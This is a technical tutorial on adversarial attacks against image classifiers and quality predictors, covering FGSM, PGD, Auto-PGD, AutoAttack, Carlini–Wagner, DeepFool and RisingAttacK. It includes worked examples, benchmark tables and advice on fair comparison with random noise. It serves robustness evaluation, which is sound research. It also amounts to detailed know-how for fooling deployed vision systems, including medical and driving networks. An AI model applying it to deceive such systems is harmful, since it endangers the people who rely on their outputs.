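The sign function discards the sizes of the gradient's entries, and researchers disagree about whether this matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that it makes little difference in high dimensions. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) argues that the sign step points in a different direction from the gradient, and gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is ‖g‖₁/(√d · ‖g‖₂) for a gradient without zero entries. If the entries follow a bell curve, the cosine is √(2/π), or 0.80, and the angle is 37 degrees. This is why the sign step in the example with 150,528 weights had to be 25% longer than the L2 perturbation.

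With an L∞ budget, the gradient direction does worse than the sign step. If we shrink the L2 step in the four-pixel example until its largest change is 0.05, the score only drops to 0.0625 and the label stays "A". For a colour image with 150,528 values, if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the shrunken step would lower the score by a little over a quarter as much as the sign step. The criticism of the sign step is fair for an L2 budget, but it doesn't apply to a single step with an L∞ budget.

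A better reason to leave some pixels unchanged is that changing them hardly affects the score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SEGA* that a gradient entry of 0.0001 gets the same full step of ε as a large one. They set the perturbation to zero wherever the gradient's magnitude is below a threshold, which makes the change harder to see but slightly less effective. In the four-pixel example, skipping the third pixel value would leave the score at exactly 0, on the boundary.

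### Clipping, scaling and the second run

Clipping can weaken the step. If the first pixel value in the example had been 0.02 instead of 0.5, it could have fallen by only 0.02, and the score would have dropped by 0.265 instead of 0.325. The effect is largest in pictures with large black or white areas, because about half of the planned changes in those areas would push pixel values out of range.

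The budget must also be on the same scale as the network's inputs. Many programs standardise pixel values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 8 grey levels (0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1) becomes 0.125. Someone who forgets this conversion and uses 0.031 changes each pixel by only 2 grey levels, and may conclude that the network is robust. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests classifiers of financial images, states its budgets on the scale from 0 to 1 and converts them for standardised inputs. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report ε, all other attack settings and the preprocessing, since accuracy under attack may be high only because the attack was badly implemented.

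If the altered image will be saved as an 8-bit file, the second run should use the saved version, because saving rounds pixel values to whole grey levels. Rounding doesn't change a sign step of a whole number of grey levels, but it often changes an L2 step. If the L2 step's entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grey level, 38% are within half a level of zero and round to zero.

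The second run also tests the linear approximation. Under this approximation, a sign step lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁, or slightly less after clipping. If the actual drop is much smaller, the network's response is nonlinear within the perturbation budget.

### What one step achieved in 2014

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports the first error rates for FGSM. The classifiers included a softmax regression and two maxout networks, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. The networks are tiny by today's standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

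| Classifier and images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The values of ε are on different scales. For the MNIST digits, 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, a clearly visible change. Preprocessing left the CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so each pixel value moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That can't be converted into grey levels without knowing the preprocessing. None of the three rates measures how often an invisible change succeeds.

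Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a logistic regression model that classified images as 3s or 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Because this model is linear, 99% is the true worst case, apart from clipping. The error rates for the maxout networks are only lower limits, because a better search might have found errors on the remaining images.

A targeted step succeeded much more often for some classes than for others. Goodfellow and colleagues started from Gaussian noise, added a multiple of the gradient of one class's probability, and checked whether a CIFAR-10 network then classified the result as that class. A single attempt always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and the average over the ten classes was 75.3%. The rates could be very different for real photographs, since the network already clearly favors one class before the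 step.

### Moving a continuous score

Some networks output a number instead of a label. A no-reference image-quality predictor, for example, estimates how people would rate a photograph, without an undistorted original to compare it with. With no label to flip, the experimenter has to state how large a shift counts as success. According to *UniAda* (2026), which attacks driving networks that output a steering angle and an acceleration, an attack normally counts as successful when it changes the prediction by more than a preset threshold.

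The gradient step is the same as before, with the score s in place of the margin. Adding ε · sign(∇ₓs) to the image raises the score, and subtracting it lowers the score. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) uses the loss 1 − s/range and steps against its gradient, which is equivalent to the step that raises the score. A squared-error loss (s − t)² is riskier because its gradient is 2(s − t)∇ₓs. If the target t is the network's score for the clean image, this gradient is zero and the step changes nothing.

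If the response is nearly linear, reversing the step should shift the score by about the same amount in the opposite direction. *IOI* (2024) found this for the quality predictor PaQ-2-PiQ, whose scores rose by 7.32% with one version of its attack and fell by 7.61% with the other. The attack starts from a single FGSM step but then processes the perturbation further, so these results are only indirect evidence about the step itself.

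Liu and colleagues measured how far FGSM shifts four quality predictors on two collections of rated photographs, CLIVE and KonIQ-10k. They scaled all scores from 0 to 100 and used ε = 0.03, about 8 grey levels. They tried to lower scores above 50 and raise the rest. The table gives the average absolute shift in points.

| Predictor | CLIVE | KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| DBCNN | 8.0 | 13.2 |
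| LinearityIQA | 12.4 | 4.8 |
| LIQE | 11.3 | 24.9 |

Each gradient came from a model other than the target, because the experiment tested attacks made without access to the target's weights. Liu and colleagues tried three source models for each target and reported the best one. The target's own gradient would probably have produced larger shifts.

These shifts don't show that an invisible change can move the score, because the altered photographs averaged only 0.73 to 0.76 on a common index of structural similarity, where identical images get 1. The least intrusive attack in the same comparison reached 0.93 to 0.94. Visible noise also makes a photograph worse, so a lower score may be correct. A rise in the score, or a fall that random noise of the same size does not cause, is stronger evidence of an error by the predictor.

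### How one step fails

An unnormalised gradient step can fail when the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1. In the formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the weights p_c add up to 1 − p_y. If the correct class leads a single competitor by 10 logits, 1 − p_y is about 0.000045, and with a lead of 20 it is about 0.000000002. The step then hardly changes the image. The sign step and the normalised step should be unaffected, because they don't depend on the overall size of the gradient.

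In practice, with the usual 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17 logits, and the logit of the correct class no longer contributes to the gradient. With a lead of somewhat more than 100, the competitors' probabilities also round to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero everywhere, so FGSM returns the original image. The experimenter can avoid this by differentiating the margin, which doesn't involve the softmax. If a continuous score comes out of a sigmoid, it is safer to differentiate the sigmoid's input. Some defences make gradients vanish in other ways, which are harder to get around.

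The score can also change nonlinearly within the budget. Suppose a sign step of size ε changed the four-pixel classifier's score to 0.3 − 6.5ε + 30ε². The gradient at the clean image and the step would be the same as before.

| ε | Score predicted from the gradient | Actual score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.05 | A |
| 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.05 | B |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 | A |

The classifier outputs "B" only for ε between 0.067 and 0.15. With a larger step, it outputs "A" again, so a full step of 0.20 fails even though a budget of 0.20 also permits the smaller step that works.

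Real networks behave like this too. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, with budgets from 1 to 40 grey levels. FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets, while methods that take many small steps soon reached 100% as the budget grew. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes a more extreme case in networks trained on FGSM images. Their loss had peaks very close to the clean image, which misdirected the FGSM step so that it did little damage.

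Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, found a similar pattern in medical imaging. Their network rates from 0 to 1 how surely a faint insert is visible in CT scans of a plastic test object, and the software then divides that score into four classes. FGSM changed the class of up to about 75% of the images at ε between 0.002 and 0.05, where they describe the changes as imperceptible. The success rate collapsed at ε of about 0.2 and above. They attribute the collapse to severe distortion of the image, but overshooting could have the same effect, and the success rate alone can't show which was responsible.

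*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a more favourable result. For one image of a handwritten 4, the logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly as ε grew, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. However, a maxout network is built from linear pieces, and a single image is weak evidence.

Trying several values of ε up to the budget therefore makes sense. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, automates this by raising ε in equal increments until the label flips or ε reaches a maximum. All the attempts can use the same gradient, so each needs only one more forward run. In the curved example, a search in increments of 0.01 would succeed at ε = 0.07.

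Scanning along one line doesn't help if the line points the wrong way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* stresses that FGSM was meant to be fast, not optimal. If one step fails, a search that recomputes the gradient at each step may still succeed. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) uses the difference between the success rates of the one-step and iterative methods as a sign of how curved the loss surface is, since the two rates should be about the same on a nearly linear surface.

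That comparison is only fair if both searches are allowed to change the image by the same amount. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) reports a total gain of 0.409 for one step and 1.821 for eight on the quality predictor Linearity, summed over budgets from 2 to 10 grey levels. But each step was one grey level, so a single step could use only a fraction of the budget, while eight steps could use most or all of it. Eight steps would have gained more than five times as much as one even on a perfectly linear predictor. The actual ratio was 4.5, so we can't infer much from the gap about how nonlinear the predictor is.

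## Searching in several steps for a stronger or smaller perturbation

A search that recomputes the gradient after each step can look for either the perturbation that changes the output most within a fixed size limit or the smallest perturbation that flips the label. A search for the smallest perturbation stops at the decision boundary, where rounding to whole grey levels may undo the flip.

Repeating a fixed-budget search with smaller and smaller ε until it fails also gives an estimate of the smallest perturbation. Either way, the length found is only an upper limit, because a better search might find a shorter perturbation.

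### Projected gradient descent

The usual fixed-budget search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both testing and training networks. For an L∞ budget, each step is

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed budget. The full procedure is:

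1. Start at a random point within the budget, for example by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. For an L∞ budget, clip each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. For an L2 budget, step along the normalised gradient instead of its sign, and if the total perturbation r is longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖r‖₂.
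4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from new random points if the computing budget allows, and keep the image with the highest loss.

The random start helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading. Without it, the method is an iterated version of FGSM.

In the curved example from the one-step search, the score after a sign step of size t was 0.3 − 6.5t + 30t², and a single step of 0.20 overshot the region where the classifier outputs "B". Suppose PGD starts from the clean image with α = 0.05 and stays on the same line. It moves to t = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The slope has changed sign at 0.15, so the search then alternates between 0.10 and 0.15. The score is −0.05 at t = 0.10 and exactly 0 at t = 0.15, so whether the search succeeds depends on where it stops. A program should therefore keep the best image of the whole run. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found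 in *AttackBench* that many published implementations return the last image instead.

The steps must also be large or numerous enough to cover the budget. After a random start, a pixel value may have to move by up to 2ε to reach the best position. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, so a pixel value could move by at most 0.4, although it might have needed to move by 0.6. This may be one reason 100 steps did better in their tests. They had trained the networks in the table below to resist PGD, which makes them much harder to fool than ordinary networks. A single FGSM step reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design to 6.4% on MNIST.

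| Search | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% | |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% | |

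To find out whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For each image, the final losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers. The solutions were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Some had a negative dot product with the gradient at the clean image, so the linear approximation would have predicted a lower loss than at the clean image.

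They conjectured from this that no other method relying on gradients of the loss would find much better solutions than PGD. Later tests support this conjecture for networks like theirs, but for some other networks PGD with the usual loss misses nearly all the errors that other searches find.

### Letting the search set its own step size

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Its alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and halves it when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of steps.

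Each move combines 75% of the new projected gradient step with 25% of the previous move. The program decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The program did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

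After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. In the curved example, this would end the alternation between 0.10 and 0.15. From t = 0.10, a step of 0.025 overshoots slightly, and a step of 0.0125 reaches t = 0.1125, where the score is −0.052, almost the lowest value on the line.

Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. The margin avoids the vanishing gradients of the cross-entropy loss, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes that dependence:

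DLR = −(Z_y − the highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 8, 5 and 2, with the first class correct, DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the margin from 3 to 30 but leaves DLR at −0.5. The formula works only for classifiers with at least three classes.

Auto-PGD was compared with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks. It beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

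| Loss | Best version of PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss made a larger difference than changing the step rule. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the margin lowered the average by more than 4 points, so it is the better choice for someone with time to make only one improvement to an ordinary PGD program.

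### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack runs four searches with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein designed it as a minimum test for claims of robustness, so that nobody would have to tune an attack for each new network. Its parts are:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
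- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation, for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, for up to 5,000 forward runs, so useless gradients don't affect it.

The attack includes targeted searches because the runner-up isn't always the easiest class to reach. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, targeting nine classes in turn beat untargeted DLR with five random starts in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet.

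Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from papers on defences, all from 2020 or earlier. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image.

| Part | Networks for which it beat the published test | Largest gap to the best part |
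|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | less than 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The 89-point gap comes from a CIFAR-10 network that seemed to keep 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but whose accuracy fell to zero with the targeted DLR loss. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the same two searches left accuracies of 44.75% and 44.28%. The conjecture about PGD therefore seems reasonable for networks trained as Mądry's was, but it may well not hold for a new defence.

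Gradient searches aren't always the strongest. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, was the most effective single attack in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST networks. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry's network to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%.

AutoAttack only tests whether the label can flip within the budget. Someone who wants the largest possible shift in a score still needs PGD or Auto-PGD, with that score in place of the loss.

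### The smallest perturbation as a compromise

Szegedy and colleagues already looked for the smallest perturbation in 2013. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, they turned the problem into a compromise between distance and loss, minimising

c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + J(θ, x′, t)

over all images x′ with pixel values between 0 and 1, where t is the chosen wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates curvature from a series of gradients. If the weight c is too large, the image stays close to the original and keeps its label. If c is too small, the label flips but the perturbation is longer than necessary. The search therefore has to run repeatedly with different values of c.

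For the four-pixel classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and a score of 0.3, the result is sensitive to c. If a sigmoid turns the score into a probability, c = 11.9 takes the image exactly to the boundary, with a perturbation of length 0.079. Raising c to 20 leaves the label unchanged, while lowering it to 5 changes the label with a perturbation of length 0.160, twice the minimum. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* says L-BFGS reliably finds adversarial examples, but required too much computation for training on them to be practical at the time.

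The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, makes the choice of c much less delicate. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(highest logit other than Z_t − Z_t, −κ)

Here c multiplies the classification term instead of the distance. That term is the clipped margin for targeted attacks, so once it reaches −κ, changing the image further cannot lower it. In the four-pixel example with κ = 0, every c above 0.042 gives the same perturbation of length 0.079, and every smaller c fails. But for a network, the result can depend on c because the search may end at different points on a curved boundary.

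The attack keeps pixel values in range by writing each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number v. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that this lets the attack use modern optimisers such as Adam, which don't handle limits on the variables. The L∞ version sets a threshold for the change to each pixel value, looks for a solution below it, then lowers the threshold and repeats until it finds none.

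Setting κ = 0 gives the smallest perturbation, but Wiyatno and colleagues warn that any slight further change may restore the original label. A larger κ guards against this but makes the perturbation longer. In the four-pixel example, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 lengthens it from 0.079 to 0.106.

### DeepFool's repeated linearisation

For a linear classifier with two classes, there is no need to search. If the score is s, the smallest L2 perturbation is

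r = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w, with length |s| / ‖w‖₂

In the four-pixel example, ‖w‖₂² = 14.25, so the smallest perturbation in the L2 norm has length |s|/‖w‖₂ = 0.3/3.775, or about 0.079. The perturbation is (−0.042, 0.021, −0.011, 0.063), which changes the image from (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) to about (0.458, 0.621, 0.389, 0.163) and the score to 0. Any further movement in the same direction flips the label. In the L∞ norm, the smallest change is |s|/‖w‖₁ = 0.3/6.5, or about 0.046 per pixel value.

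Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into a fast search for networks. At each step, their algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the shortest perturbation for that linear classifier, and moves there. It then computes new gradients and repeats the calculation until the label changes. With several classes, it moves towards the one that appears nearest. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the estimated distance to class c as

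|Z_c − Z_y| / ‖∇ₓZ_c − ∇ₓZ_y‖₂

where y is the original class.

On the earlier curved score, 0.3 − 6.5t + 30t², the L∞ version of the search nearly reaches the boundary at t = 0.0667 in three steps, moving to t = 0.0462, 0.0633 and 0.0665. These are the steps of Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero.

The same formula works for a continuous score s, such as an image-quality prediction. The first estimate of the distance to the nearest image that scores 5 points lower is 5/‖∇ₓs‖₂.

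*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool cannot guarantee the shortest perturbation for a network. Each step takes the shortest route from the current image, but several steps in slightly different directions can end at a boundary point that isn't the nearest to the original image. According to Papernot and colleagues, DeepFool also can't be directed toward a particular wrong label.

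FAB, the third part of AutoAttack, uses the same linearisation but also pulls the image back towards the original. It can also restart from new points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends setting their distance from the original to half the length of the shortest perturbation found so far, which keeps the search close to the original. Each FAB step takes one backward and two forward passes.

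### Using the gradients of many outputs

Some goals involve several logits at once. Stacking the input gradients of all the logits gives the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each pixel value. For ImageNet images of the usual size, J has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. For a small perturbation r, the product J·r approximates the changes in all the logits.

A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian gives perturbation patterns at right angles to each other, called right singular vectors. Each has a singular value, which is the L2 norm of the change in the logits per unit length of the pattern. In this case, at most 1,000 patterns have a nonzero singular value.

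The pattern with the largest singular value may not be a good adversarial perturbation. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the gradients of the two logits are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The top pattern changes only the first pixel value and has a singular value of 4.24, but it changes both logits equally, so the margin between them stays the same. The other pattern has a singular value of 1.41 and changes the margin by 2 per unit. A search for a label flip should therefore decompose differences between logits rather than the logits themselves.

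The decomposition is also accurate only near the image. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that, on average over 2,000 test images, adversarial perturbations align less with the top singular vector as they grow.

Singular vectors can also produce a single perturbation that works on many images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Khrulkov and Oseledets computed them for hidden layers using only 64 images, and the resulting perturbations changed the labels of more than 60% of 50,000 images. A related method stacks the normalised gradients of many images and takes their most common direction. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation of why this works.

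*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presents RisingAttacK, which uses the decomposition to try to make a chosen list of K classes the network's top K answers, in the chosen order. With K = 1, this is an ordinary targeted attack.

At each step, RisingAttacK linearises the relevant differences between logits and searches for the smallest perturbation that puts the logits in the chosen order. That perturbation must be a combination of the right singular vectors, because any other component would add length without changing the linearised logits. For a list of 20 classes, this reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to about 100. The singular vectors span the same directions as the gradients of the logit differences, so the method still relies on input gradients. If the search runs too long without reaching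 the chosen order, the method minimises the change from the current image instead of the original.

The printed derivation multiplies a set of inequalities by a matrix that can have negative entries, which doesn't generally preserve the inequalities. The reduced problem may therefore have a different solution from the full one. The reported success rates don't depend on this step, because they count images for which the network actually produces the chosen order.

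Paniagua and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly, with five random target lists per photograph for each K. They compared RisingAttacK with their earlier method, QuadAttacK, which first searches in the network's internal features. The table gives the results after 60 steps, with RisingAttacK first in each pair.

| Network | Success, K = 1 | L2 norm, K = 1 | Largest change in grey levels, K = 1 | Success, K = 30 |
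|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% / 100.0% | 0.61 / 1.44 | 1.6 / 2.1 | 66.4% / 20.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% / 100% | 0.70 / 1.52 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 40.7% / 0% |
| ViT-B | 93.9% / 100.0% | 0.44 / 1.57 | 1.5 / 2.1 | 95.3% / 32.7% |
| DEiT-B | 97.9% / 100% | 0.33 / 1.39 | 1.3 / 1.6 | 51.5% / 6.4% |

The norms are averages over successful attacks only. The paper's L1 and L2 headings appear to be swapped, since a perturbation's L1 norm can't be smaller than its L2 norm. The table therefore lists the smaller values as L2.

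Paniagua and colleagues conclude that RisingAttacK consistently outperforms QuadAttacK, but they use their own score, which multiplies success rates by ratios of norms. For single labels, QuadAttacK succeeded at least as often on all four networks. For lists of five on ViT-B, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for RisingAttacK. RisingAttacK's clear advantages are perturbations with a smaller L2 norm and much higher success rates on long lists. It was faster for single labels, but for lists of 30 it took 17 to 43 seconds per image, compared with 3 to 5 for QuadAttacK.

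A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.61 spread over 150,528 pixel values changes a typical value by 0.4 grey levels, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase most of the changes.

### Ranking the searches at equal cost

Papers introducing a new attack usually include a comparison that favours it, often because it uses more gradient evaluations than the older attacks. To compare attacks fairly, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most with some kind of defence.

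For each image, the benchmark was the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks found. They plotted how accuracy falls as the budget grows and compared each attack's curve with the benchmark's. An attack that matches the benchmark on every image gets an optimality score of 100%, and one that never succeeds within the range of budgets gets 0%. To include fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which each one worked. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

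| Attack | Optimality, L2 | Backward passes, L2 | Optimality, L∞ | Backward passes, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 92.9% | 755 | 97.5% | 755 |
| DDN | 92.9% | 998 | | |
| One gradient step, several ε | 37.9% | 20 | 62.9% | 20 |
| Carlini–Wagner | | | 62.5% | 640 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 40.6% | 255 | 46.8% | 128 |

DDN ranked first for L2 on both image collections. After each step, it slightly lengthens or shortens the perturbation, depending on whether the label has flipped. The targeted version of Auto-PGD ranked first for L∞ on both collections. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Carlini–Wagner, because most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the search to fit the limit.

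Under L∞, DeepFool did worse than a single gradient direction tried at several values of ε, and under L2 it did only slightly better. Most of the networks had defences, so these results are weak evidence of how well DeepFool works on networks without them. They do show that the distances DeepFool finds can be far too long, which would make a network look more robust than it is.

Scores sometimes varied more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. On ImageNet with an L∞ budget, one implementation of Auto-PGD scored 97% and another 39.1%. The better one used the DLR loss by default and the other used cross-entropy, which fits Croce and Hein's results on the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget, Auto-PGD's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% in a library that used five random starts instead of one, because the extra starts used up the passes needed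 to try smaller budgets.

Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't determine the step size. None of the winners used a fixed step size. No attack scored 100%, which supports running several and keeping the best result for each image. The benchmark is the best result found so far, so the true minimum may be lower.

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) compares attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to examine when an attack's success reflects a real risk of errors under noise. It uses random perturbations ranging from noise with no preferred direction to noise concentrated around the adversarial direction. The attack that finds the shortest perturbation isn't necessarily the best for assessing this risk, because that perturbation may cause an error when almost all nearby perturbations don't.

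### Choosing a search

The right search depends on whether the experimenter wants the largest shift, a label flip within a budget, or the distance to the boundary. The numbers of gradient evaluations below follow from the settings above, with one forward and one backward pass counted as one evaluation.

| Question | Search | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| How far can a loss or score move within ε? | Auto-PGD, or PGD with several step sizes | About 100 per run |
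| Can any perturbation within ε flip the label? | AutoAttack | Up to 1,900, plus about 5,900 forward passes |
| Roughly how far away is the boundary? | DeepFool | About 30 for ten classes and three steps |
| What is the smallest perturbation that flips the label? | DDN for L2, Auto-PGD with decreasing ε for L∞ | About 1,000 |
| What is the smallest perturbation that gives a chosen label? | Carlini–Wagner | Up to 10,000 for each value of c |
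| Can a perturbation produce a chosen ranking? | RisingAttacK | About 420 for one class and 60 steps, more for longer lists |

For an ordinary network, 20 steps of PGD are often enough to change the predicted label. Once one search changes the label for an image, a program can skip the remaining searches for that image, so searches that need more computation matter mainly when the faster ones fail.

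## Comparing the result with random noise of equal size

A successful search finds a perturbation that flips the label, but any other change of the same size might have done so too. To find out whether the direction matters, the experimenter repeats the test with random noise of equal norm and treats both perturbations alike in every other way:

- Use the same images for both, and only images that the network labels correctly before any change. Otherwise its ordinary errors count as successes for the noise.
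- Match the norms after clipping, not before.
- Apply the same success criterion. If any wrong label counts as a success for the noise, it should count for the gradient perturbation too.
- Draw many noise patterns for each image. Report the share of patterns that flip the label and the share of images for which at least one pattern does.

A single noise pattern is not a fair comparison for a search that keeps the best of several hundred images, but trying more patterns increases the noise's effect only slightly. For a linear classifier with d = 150,528, the most damaging of 2,000 random patterns lowers the margin by about 1/113 as much as a gradient step of the same L2 length.

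Clipping pixel values to the valid range can make the noise and the gradient step unequal in size. Suppose 30% of an image's pixel values are already at 0 or 1, and the noise adds or subtracts ε at random. About half of the changes to those values would leave the valid range, so clipping reduces the noise's L2 norm by about 8%. The gradient step could lose none or all of its changes to those values, depending on the signs of the gradient.

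How the program stores the images can matter more than either of these. Ford and colleagues tested a network on ImageNet photographs with heavy Gaussian noise. The network classified 57% correctly when the program added the noise in memory, but only 10% when the program loaded the noisy images from compressed JPEG files, although people could hardly see the difference. The program should therefore save both kinds of altered image in the same file format or keep both in memory.

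Recording the change in the margin makes the comparison useful even if no noise pattern flips the label. A hundred random noise patterns are enough to estimate the standard deviation of that change to within about 7%. Dividing the drop in margin from the gradient step by this standard deviation shows how much the direction contributes.

### Gaussian, uniform and random-sign noise

"Equal size" means different things for different kinds of noise. Random-sign noise adds or subtracts exactly ε at each position. Uniform noise adds a number drawn evenly from between −ε and ε, so its average square is ε²/3 and its L2 length is 1/√3, or 58%, as long as that of random-sign noise. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and has no upper limit. Among 150,528 Gaussian values, the largest in absolute value is typically about 4.6σ.

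The table shows what this means for a colour image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, before clipping.

| Noise | Largest change, in grey levels | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Random sign, ±8 grey levels | 8 | 12.2 |
| Uniform, between −8 and 8 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Uniform, between −13.9 and 13.9 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 grey levels | about 37 | 12.2 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.7 grey levels | about 8 | 2.7 |

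Under the linear approximation, the typical change in the margin is proportional to the L2 length of the noise. Gaussian noise scaled so that its largest change is 8 grey levels therefore typically changes the margin less than a quarter as much as random-sign noise with the same L∞ norm. Choosing Gaussian noise for the comparison would make the gradient look more impressive.

Random-sign noise is the natural comparison for an FGSM step because it matches the step in both L∞ and L2 norm. For an L2 step, the experimenter can draw Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, and rescale it to the length of the step.

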